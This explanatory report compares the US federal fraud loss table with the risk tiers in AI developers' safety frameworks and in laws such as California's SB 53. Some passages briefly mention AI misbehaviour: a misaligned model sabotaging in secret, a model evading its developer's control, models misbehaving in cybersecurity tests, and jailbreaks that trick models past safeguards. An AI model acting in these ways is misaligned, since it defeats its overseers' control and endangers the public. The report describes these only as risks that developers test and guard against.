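# What fraud sentencing tables teach about grading AI risks

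## How the fraud loss table turns dollars into a prison term

Federal courts in the United States grade a fraud mainly by the money it cost. A judge estimates the loss in dollars, finds it in a table of sixteen steps, and adds the points for that step to a total that leads to a recommended prison term. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some of the lawmakers who regulate them, now grade uncertain harms in a similar way, by sorting AI models and risks into a few tiers and attaching safeguards or limits to each. The fraud table has been amended, criticized and litigated for nearly forty years. This report covers which of its failures the AI tiers are likely to repeat and what their designers can do about it.

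### The Commission and its guidelines

Before the reforms of the 1980s, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the maximum Congress had set for the crime. A parole commission then decided how much of it the prisoner would serve, often only about a third, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Historical Background to Guidelines Manual*. Sentences for similar crimes by similar people also varied widely. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to address both problems and to make punishments rise in proportion to the severity of the crime.

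The Act created the United States Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch with seven voting members. The Commission writes the sentencing guidelines, a manual for calculating a recommended prison term from the facts of the crime and the offender's record. The first edition took effect on November 1, 1987, and the Commission has amended it many times. It generally sends amendments to Congress by May 1, and they usually take effect that November unless Congress intervenes.

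The U.S. Sentencing Commission chose dollars as the main measure for economic crime, though the 1984 Act did not require a dollar scale for fraud. As summarized in the Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), Congress listed seven factors for the Commission to consider when it graded offenses, including the nature and degree of the harm, the community's view of how serious the crime is, and the deterrent effect of a sentence. The list includes harm to property but no dollar amounts.

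The guidelines bound judges, with limited exceptions, until 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. Judges had been raising mandatory ranges based on facts that no jury had found, and the Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. It kept the guidelines but made them advisory. A judge today must first correctly calculate the guideline range, the span of months that the manual recommends. The judge then weighs the wider factors that Congress set, such as the circumstances of the offense, the defendant's history and the need to compensate victims, and chooses a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment. For stated reasons, the judge may impose a sentence outside the range, which the guidelines call a variance.

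The sentencing range is advisory, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* describes it as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. In fiscal year 2025, judges stayed within the range in only 41 percent of theft and fraud cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction, and Fraud*.

### Two tables

One guideline, §2B1.1, covers fraud, theft, embezzlement, forgery and property damage. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has counted more than 300 federal statutes whose violations can be sentenced under it. Most people sentenced under it in 2017 had broken a general fraud law, such as the one against fraud by wire, radio or television. In fiscal 2025 judges sentenced 4,804 people under §2B1.1, about 7 percent of all federal cases.

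The calculation starts from a base offense level, which under §2B1.1 is 7 if the crime carries a maximum sentence of twenty years or more, and 6 otherwise. The judge adds levels for the loss, then adds or subtracts levels for other features of the case. The judge then looks up the total, called the offense level, in a second table, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025). It has a row for each of 43 offense levels and a column for each of six criminal history categories, with Category I for people with little or no record. The cell where the row and column meet gives the guideline range in months.

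The first two columns below are the loss table in force since November 1, 2026, from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The third column, added here, is calculated from the Sentencing Table and shows the sentencing range for a first offender with a base level of 7 and no adjustments other than loss.

| Loss (the highest row that applies) | Levels added | First offender's range (months) |
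|---|---|---|
| $9,000 or less | no increase | 0–6 |
| More than $9,000 | 2 | 4–10 |
| More than $20,000 | 4 | 8–14 |
| More than $55,000 | 6 | 12–18 |
| More than $150,000 | 8 | 18–24 |
| More than $200,000 | 10 | 24–30 |
| More than $350,000 | 12 | 30–37 |
| More than $750,000 | 14 | 37–46 |
| More than $2,000,000 | 16 | 46–57 |
| More than $5,000,000 | 18 | 57–71 |
| More than $15,000,000 | 20 | 70–87 |
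| More than $35,000,000 | 22 | 87–108 |
| More than $90,000,000 | 24 | 108–135 |
| More than $200,000,000 | 26 | 135–168 |
| More than $350,000,000 | 28 | 168–210 |
| More than $750,000,000 | 30 | 210–262 |

(The statutory maximum still applies. A single count of wire fraud ordinarily carries no more than 240 months, so the last range would stop there.)

The package of amendments that went to Congress in spring 2026 raised the table's dollar thresholds to account for inflation and kept all sixteen rows, including the "no increase" row. Some law-firm alerts wrongly told clients that the amendments cut the table to eight tiers. That change was only a proposal, which would have merged neighboring rows into wider ones. The Commission voted to publish it in December 2025 and took comments until February. The law firm Steptoe correctly listed it among the proposals that the Commission had put off.

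Each threshold in the table is between 1.3 and 3 times the one before it, while each row adds two offense levels. Two levels change the guideline range by about a quarter, according to a rule of thumb in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing* (2026). The prison term therefore grows far more slowly than the loss. Between the row that starts at $200,000 and the row that starts at $750 million, the threshold grows 3,750-fold, while the bottom of the range grows just under ninefold, from 24 months to 210.

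In the middle of the table, each range also starts where the one below it ends. For a first offender, a loss of exactly $750,000 leads to a range of 30 to 37 months, and a loss of $750,001 leads to 37 to 46 months. The loss can then more than double, to $2 million, without changing the range.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a man spends two years emailing false invoices to companies in other states and collects $1.2 million. Prosecutors charge him with wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications across state lines to carry out a scheme to defraud. He has no earlier convictions.

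Wire fraud carries a maximum of twenty years, so the defendant starts at level 7. A loss of $1.2 million falls between $750,000 and $2 million, which adds 14 levels and brings him to 21. His clean record puts him in criminal history category I. The sentencing range for level 21 and category I is 37 to 46 months.

Two thirds of those 21 levels come from the loss. If he had done the same things but collected only $9,000, he would have stayed at level 7, with a range of 0 to 6 months. A criminal record can matter as much, but only if it is long. The same fraud by someone in the highest criminal history category, VI, leads to a range of 77 to 96 months.

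Suppose the invoices went to a dozen companies and all of them paid. An offense with ten or more victims adds 2 levels, which brings him to level 23 and a range of 46 to 57 months. Suppose he also hid the money by running it through shell companies and foreign accounts. Judges ordinarily treat that as "sophisticated means", which adds another 2 levels. At level 25 the range is 57 to 71 months. Together the two enhancements add twenty months to the bottom of the range. To reach level 25 on loss alone, he would have had to steal more than $5 million.

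In fiscal 2025, judges raised the offense level for the number of victims or the extent of harm to them in 33 percent of §2B1.1 cases, and for sophisticated means in 20 percent. The loss table raised it far more often, for 4,278 of the 4,767 people (about nine in ten) for whom the U.S. Sentencing Commission had complete guideline information that year. The table can also add up to 30 levels, while a typical enhancement adds 2. A few other provisions add more than 2, such as the 6 levels for causing substantial financial hardship to 25 or more victims, but none adds nearly as many as the table's upper rows.

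The man's level can also come down, and usually would. A defendant who pleads guilty and accepts responsibility normally gets 2 levels off, and a third if the level was 16 or more and the prosecutors ask for it. Since 2023, people with no criminal history points can also get 2 levels off if they meet certain conditions, such as not having personally caused substantial financial hardship. In fiscal 2025, 52 percent of people sentenced under §2B1.1 received this reduction. If the man gets all 5 levels off, the plain version of his case falls from level 21 to level 16, and the range from 37–46 months to 21–27. The version with a dozen victims and shell companies falls from level 25 to level 20, for a range of 33–41 months.

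The judge will start from this range, which is based on the $1.2 million loss, but may still find it too high or too low for this man and impose a variance.

### Who decides what the loss was

In an ordinary American fraud trial, the jury decides guilt but does not have to decide how much money the victims lost, because the amount is generally not an element of the crime. The judge finds the loss later, at sentencing, by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the figure is more likely right than wrong. This is a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a jury needs to convict. *Booker* lets judges keep finding such facts so long as the resulting sentencing range does not bind them.

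The figure doesn't have to be exact. Under the commentary to §2B1.1 in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the court "need only make a reasonable estimate of the loss", and appeals courts are supposed to give that estimate appropriate deference. The commentary lists several ways of getting there. A judge may use the market value of what the defendant took, or the cost of repairing what he damaged. Where there are too many victims to examine one by one, the judge may multiply their approximate number by the average loss. If there was a loss and nobody can reasonably determine it, the judge may use the defendant's gain instead. (What counts as loss in the first place, including money the offender meant to take and never got, is a contested matter of its own.)

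The loss estimate usually covers much more than the crime of conviction. For offenses that the guidelines grade by total harm or quantity, the judge counts everything in the same course of conduct or common scheme. In an example from the Commission, a dealer who makes three sales of 10, 15 and 20 grams of cocaine, but is convicted of only one, is sentenced on all 45 grams. Likewise, if the man with the invoices pleads guilty to one count, for a single email that brought in $40,000, his loss for sentencing is still $1.2 million.

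After conviction, a probation officer investigates the case and writes a report for the judge that proposes a loss figure and a sentencing range. The prosecution and defense can object, and the judge rules on any remaining disputes, sometimes after hearing from accountants for both sides.

Often little about the loss is left to dispute, because well over nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty and many of their plea agreements already address it. The two sides may agree on a number, or only on a row of the table, such as "more than $750,000 but not more than $2,000,000", since only the row affects the offense level. The agreement ordinarily doesn't bind the judge, who can find a different figure based on the evidence. But a judge has little reason to look for one after hearing the same number from both lawyers and from a probation officer who has relied largely on the prosecution's file.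 So for a large share of defendants, the lawyers negotiate the most important number in the case, and there is never a contested hearing about it.

An error in the loss figure matters more when the figure is near the edge of a row. The estimate of $1.2 million could be too high by $400,000 or too low by $800,000 and the man would still be in the same row. For a fraud of about $760,000, an error of 2 percent can move the bottom of the sentencing range by seven months and the top by nine.

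### Where the cases fall

The dollar amounts in the fraud loss table run from petty theft to some of the largest frauds in history, and most people sentenced under it fall somewhere in between. The table below shows everyone in the Commission's loss figures for fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), with counts from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Economic Crimes Guidelines*. The second and third columns use the lower thresholds, dating from 2015, that judges were applying at the time. The last column shows how the Commission re-sorted the same people under the thresholds now in force.

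| Levels added | Loss, fiscal 2024 thresholds | People | Same people, current thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $6,500 or less | 545 | 603 |
| 2 | More than $6,500 | 198 | 245 |
| 4 | More than $15,000 | 479 | 565 |
| 6 | More than $40,000 | 553 | 758 |
| 8 | More than $95,000 | 396 | 264 |
| 10 | More than $150,000 | 483 | 466 |
| 12 | More than $250,000 | 638 | 608 |
| 14 | More than $550,000 | 679 | 603 |
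| 16 | More than $1,500,000 | 432 | 397 |
| 18 | More than $3,500,000 | 300 | 265 |
| 20 | More than $9,500,000 | 136 | 92 |
| 22 | More than $25,000,000 | 66 | 56 |
| 24 | More than $65,000,000 | 26 | 15 |
| 26 | More than $150,000,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 28 | More than $250,000,000 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | More than $550,000,000 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 4,947 people counted in 2024, the largest group was in the row for losses between $550,000 and $1.5 million. The man with the invoices would have been in that row, and he gets 14 levels under either version. The lowest row held 545 people, about one in nine. The top five rows, nearly a third of the table, held 108 people, or 2 percent, and only three of them were in the highest row.

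In fiscal 2025 the spread of people across the table's rows was much like the year before, with 489 in the lowest row and 6 in the highest. The dollar amounts were even more lopsided. The median loss was $239,730, which under the current table adds 10 levels and gives a first offender at base level 7 a range of 24 to 30 months. The mean was about $5.4 million, more than twenty times the median, because a small number of very large frauds pull it up.

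The inflation adjustment kept the number of rows the same, but under the new thresholds 1,850 of the 4,947 people from fiscal 2024, or 37 percent, would have dropped one row and lost 2 levels. All 264 people in the new row for losses between $150,000 and $200,000 would have come from the row above, compared with 58 of the 603 in the new lowest row. The three people in the highest row would have dropped to the second-highest, leaving the top row empty.

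## How developers and lawmakers sort AI risks into tiers

Judges use the loss table to grade a fraud after it has happened, but AI developers have to grade a model before anyone has used it to do serious harm. For the outcomes that worry developers most, such as an engineered pandemic, there are no past cases to grade from. The leading developers grade their models under frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the steps it will take when a model has one. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

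### How a framework works

Under a framework, the developer chooses a risk area, describes a capability threshold within it, tests the model, assigns a risk tier, and applies the safeguards for that tier.

Developers grade only the risks they choose to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the building of better AI. OpenAI adds a risk to this list only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either too sudden to stop or impossible to undo. Other developers choose different risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for hacking, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has none. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking skill and blocks some hacking requests.

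A capability threshold is described in words. Anthropic's lower biological threshold covers AI systems that can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It specifies who gets the help but leaves "significantly" to judgment.

Some thresholds are more quantitative. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to speed up further. Doubling the pace means making two years of ordinary progress in one, which squares the yearly gain because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and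 algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81 times.

Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold by giving it tasks that resemble the dangerous one. These include exam questions, design problems that a computer can score, and exercises in which people work with the model and experts grade the result. Testers often use a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its capability levels, so that it is warned before a model reaches them.

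AI developers use judgment as well as test results to assign a tier. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, its experts weigh the evidence and write an argument, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. In a fraud case, a judge has discretion over the loss figure but the table then fixes the number of levels, whereas an AI developer has discretion over both the evidence and the tier assigned on the basis of it.

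The last step is to apply safeguards. At its lower biological threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block the dangerous ones, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Three frameworks side by side

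The table below sets out the three developers' frameworks. The OpenAI column follows the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Google DeepMind column follows the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
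|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
| Number of tiers | Four thresholds: two for weapons, one for each other area | Two in each area, High and Critical | One or two "critical capability levels" in each area |
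| What triggers a tier | The model has the described ability, or people rely on it in the described way | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open new ones | The model reaches the described ability |
| What follows | Planned safeguards for each threshold, reported in public Risk Reports | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) before release, and tighter security for the weights |
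| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | A corporate governance body |

A "misaligned" AI pursues ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment risk depends partly on how people use the system. It applies to AI that a company or government relies on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive assets, and that is skilled enough at acting alone and in secret that it could plausibly sabotage something important. The same model could meet this threshold at an AI company that lets it help train its successors, but not when used as a homework helper.

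The consequences differ more than they appear to in the table. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that crosses the automated research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards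 were at least as good.

As written, OpenAI's tiers have a more direct effect, since a model rated High should not be released until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

All three companies make the decision internally. The outside check Anthropic promises is a published review of its Risk Reports, which is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can also ask for a review.

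### Capability, severity and expected harm

Developers and lawmakers can base tiers on what a model can do, how bad an outcome would be, or the expected harm, which is the likelihood of an outcome multiplied by its severity. These measures can rank the same risks differently. Suppose a model with expert knowledge of biology creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Another model, with ordinary abilities, runs hospital equipment and has a 1 in 2 chance each year of causing a failure that kills 200. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year in both cases, but by severity the attack is 5,000 times worse. A capability tier for biology would include only the first model.

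The tiers in the three frameworks mostly grade capability, but their descriptions also include severity. Anthropic's biological thresholds concern weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and OpenAI's tiers refer to "severe harm", which the company defines with numbers. Several of Google DeepMind's levels also depend on whether the capability would add to expected harm on a severe scale.

Adding safeguards should lower a model's expected harm, but it doesn't change the model's capability grade. Anthropic's newest model, for example, comes in two versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both versions have the same capability grade because they share the same underlying model, but the expected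 harm from each depends on how well the safeguards and the vetting work. Releasing Mythos to everyone would presumably raise the expected harm a great deal without moving the model up a tier.

Anthropic grades expected harm in its Risk Reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. These verbal grades can change even when the capability tiers do not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document of test results released with that model on September 1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

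An outside reviewer has already reached different conclusions on the two scales. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to private data from Anthropic when it examined the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Both findings can be right, because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low. A developer defeats the threshold's purpose if it treats low risk as a reason to say the threshold has not been crossed.

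### The numbers in laws and frameworks

The companies wrote their frameworks before there were laws on the subject. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explainer from the AI governance research organization GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and is the clearest case of a severity line in law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count:

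- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, but the law leaves the number of tiers and where they start to each developer. In federal sentencing, by contrast, the U.S. Sentencing Commission writes one loss table that applies to every defendant.

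The severity figures in use are far apart:

| Source | What it mainly grades | Severity figure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Severity, if the risk is foreseeable and material | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Capability to cause harm of this size | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
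| Anthropic, novel weapons threshold | Capability to help build weapons of this kind | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, "severe" harm | Capability, partly expected harm | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability, with a separate estimate of expected harm | None |

A cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion worth of equipment would be twenty times California's threshold but well below OpenAI's. Anthropic's comparison is to COVID-19, which is higher still, with more than seven million deaths by the official count alone. Fifteen of the loss table's sixteen rows end at or below $750 million, which is less than the lowest figure anyone uses for AI.

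These numbers also serve a different purpose from those in the loss table. Each sets the threshold above which a harm is covered at all, and SB 53 does not distinguish 50,000 deaths from 51. A developer can't measure these harms in a model, so it has to judge whether the model could contribute to a harm that large, which depends on the model's capabilities.

According to a footnote in its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than adopting the legal definition, and deals with statutes such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI similarly published a second framework in May 2026 to cover California's law and the EU's code. Both companies therefore assess a new model under at least two sets of definitions.

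The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has stricter requirements for tiers than SB 53. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations. The Act presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power pose systemic risk. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories must address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, they must define measurable risk tiers that describe model capabilities. They may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

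That last requirement means the scale always has room above the model, much as the loss table has top rows that hardly anyone reaches. The Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, which they can express in words, a matrix or numbers. Like SB 53, it lets developers decide where the tiers fall.

The Code has probably already added tiers. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers manipulation, but the Anthropic system card for Mythos 5.1 refers to a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell within the range associated with that tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between strong models and the campaign targeted simulated people.

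### One model and two biological thresholds

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, is an example of how the tiers work in practice. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1, the lower one, concerns helping people with basic training produce known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the bar does not rise as AI improves.

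Anthropic already treated its recent models as having CB-1 abilities, so the open question for Mythos 5.2 was whether it had crossed CB-2. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either, and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as Mythos 5.

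The evidence for Mythos 5.1 came from computer-scored tests and exercises with human experts. In one computer-scored test, the model designed RNA sequences. In another, it predicted whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would still package their DNA. The RNA test allowed the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (chunks of text), while human participants were told to spend two to three hours. A million tokens cost about $50 at the time, so a funded weapons team could afford to give the model far more.

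The assessment of Mythos 5.2 relied heavily on exercises with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary by a writer who reviews each new system card, quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said that they could not have completed the task in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 8.4 days.

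By those numbers the model helped a great deal, and more than Opus 5.5 did. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2 because the plans were not good enough. No report to date had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model brought in literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that it was very capable at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. The test for CB-2 is whether the model can replace a top specialist, and specialists are hired largely for that kind of judgment.

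Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. The complaint is fair because, although a feasibility score of 3 is clearly too low, Anthropic has not committed to a score that would be high enough, so readers outside the company can't tell how close the model came. Mowshowitz also doubted that this way of testing would catch the first model to make the jump before that model was released.

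Under CB-1, Anthropic keeps its existing protections. If Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2, the company's own plan would have committed it to applying protections at least as strong to more uses, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon, and sharing recommendations with policymakers. The industry-wide list includes stronger measures, such as security roughly at level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organization, which is meant to stop even well-funded thieves from taking the model's weights. Anthropic does not commit to that list, so its protections differ less between the two tiers than the threats do.

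In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, though the assessment was uncertain. On November 10, the day after the card's date, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026) quotes the reason in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the filing. The company based its decision on the models it expected to build and on how fast its work was advancing as a whole, and not on the performance of its existing models. The policy allows this because it refers to a pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects.

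The threshold thus applies to the company's whole research effort, so testing a single model cannot show whether it has been met. Mowshowitz had objected to the system card's judgment because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. But that estimate is not enough to show that the threshold has been met either, because under a clarification from July, it is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady.

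Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to more work on security, fuller logs of its AI development, and outside review of its Risk Reports, but doesn't require it to stop releasing models. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed the company's voluntary actions alongside proposed principles for AI legislation. The policy's only provision for such a pause is a general statement that Anthropic would strongly consider one even where its specific commitments don't apply.

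## What a grade measures and what it leaves out

Judges cannot measure the seriousness of a fraud directly, so the loss table uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

### The case for counting dollars

The argument for using dollars as the proxy has three premises:

1. The seriousness of a fraud depends on how much harm it did and how much the offender is to blame.
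2. The dollars lost rise and fall with both.
3. Courts can count dollars.

If all three hold, courts should grade frauds by the dollars lost. The Commission reasons similarly in the background notes to §2B1.1 of the *Guidelines Manual*. It makes loss a principal factor because it considers loss a measure of both the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's relative culpability.

Few people would dispute the first premise, although Congress listed more factors. The premise's weakness is that it includes both blame and harm but no rule for combining them. For example, a botched fraud can involve a lot of blame and no harm.

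The second premise has more serious problems, starting with blame. Suppose the man with the false invoices had paid a clerk $700 a week to fill in the forms, and the clerk knew what they were for. A judge holds each member of a joint scheme responsible for what the others did to further it, if those acts were reasonably foreseeable and within what that member agreed to. Over two years the clerk earned about $73,000 and the scheme took in $1.2 million, but the clerk and the man both get 14 levels for loss.

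The guidelines adjust for each person's role separately. An organizer can get up to 4 extra levels, depending on the size of the scheme, and a participant with a minimal role can get 4 off. With the full reduction and no other adjustments, the clerk is at level 17, which has a range of 24 to 30 months. If the judge counted only the clerk's wages, the range would be 12 to 18 months even before a reduction for a small role.

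Dollars are also an uneven guide to harm. A $30,000 fraud may take everything a retired bus driver has, while a large bank might not notice the loss. The table adds 4 levels in both cases. The guidelines correct for this too, adding 2 levels if the fraud causes one victim substantial financial hardship and 2 more if the offender knew or should have known that the victim was unusually vulnerable. Together, these additions move a first offender from a range of 8–14 months to one of 18–24. The offender would face the same range for taking $160,000 from the bank, so the guidelines treat ruining the bus driver as roughly equal to taking another $130,000 from the bank. Critics have told the U.S. Sentencing Commission that §2B1.1 fails to reflect the offender's culpability or the harm to victims.

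The third premise holds partly because the Commission made it true by definition. Only "pecuniary harm" counts as loss, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 827* defines that as harm that is monetary or "readily measurable in money". The definition expressly leaves out emotional distress, damage to reputation and other non-economic harm. Courts can count the dollars because the Commission has already removed whatever they could not count. (Even the countable part is an estimate, and the error in it can be large.)

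Which costs count as loss also depends on the crime. In an ordinary fraud, a judge counts only the harm that the offender knew, or reasonably should have known, might result. In a computer crime, the judge also counts what victims spent on responding to the attack, assessing the damage and restoring their systems, plus the revenue they lost while service was down, whether or not these losses were foreseeable. A judge can therefore assign different losses to two crimes that cost their victims the same amount.

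Another measure might not do better. Before 1984, judges weighed harm and blame directly, and the uneven results led Congress to act. The best defense of the loss table seems to be that a crude measure every judge applies in the same way can be fairer overall than a subtle one each judge applies differently. This defense depends on judges agreeing about what "loss" means, and in 2022 they began to disagree.

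### A fraud that cost nobody anything

Frederick Banks opened accounts with Gain Capital, a foreign currency broker, and made electronic deposits into them from bank accounts that didn't contain the money. He then tried to withdraw the funds before the broker noticed. According to Dechert's *Third Circuit Rejects Use Of “Intended Loss” as Enhancement* (2022), his deposits totaled $324,000, and he attempted dozens of withdrawals and transfers worth $264,000. All of them failed, and Gain Capital lost nothing. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to more than eight years.

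The judge added 12 levels for the loss, according to JD Supra's *Is This the Beginning of a Sentencing Revolution?*. For a first offender at base level 7, those levels raise the sentencing range from 0 to 6 months to 30 to 37 months.

The text of the guideline at the time referred only to "loss". The 12 levels came from the commentary, the explanatory notes that the Commission publishes with each guideline. The commentary defined loss as the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the foreseeable monetary harm that a crime caused. Intended loss is the monetary harm that the offender "purposely sought to inflict". It counts even if the harm was impossible, as when someone tries to defraud an undercover agent or claims more from an insurer than the policy covers.

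Banks appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, which ruled for him on November 30, 2022, in an opinion by Judge Jane Roth. Bloomberg Law's *Absence of ‘Loss’ in Wire Fraud Case Requires Resentencing* (2022) reported that he was entitled to a lower sentence. In a later case, the Third Circuit restated the holding of *United States v. Banks* that the ordinary meaning of "loss" is "the loss the victim actually suffered". The judges thought the word was clear, so they gave no weight to commentary that broadened its meaning.

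There are good arguments for grading fraud by intended loss and for grading it by actual loss. Banks was no less to blame because the broker's checks stopped his fraud, and if judges count only actual loss, they give a lighter sentence to anyone who happens to pick a careful victim. But a victim who loses nothing has not suffered the harm that the table is supposed to measure, and prosecutors can inflate an intended loss far more easily than an actual one.

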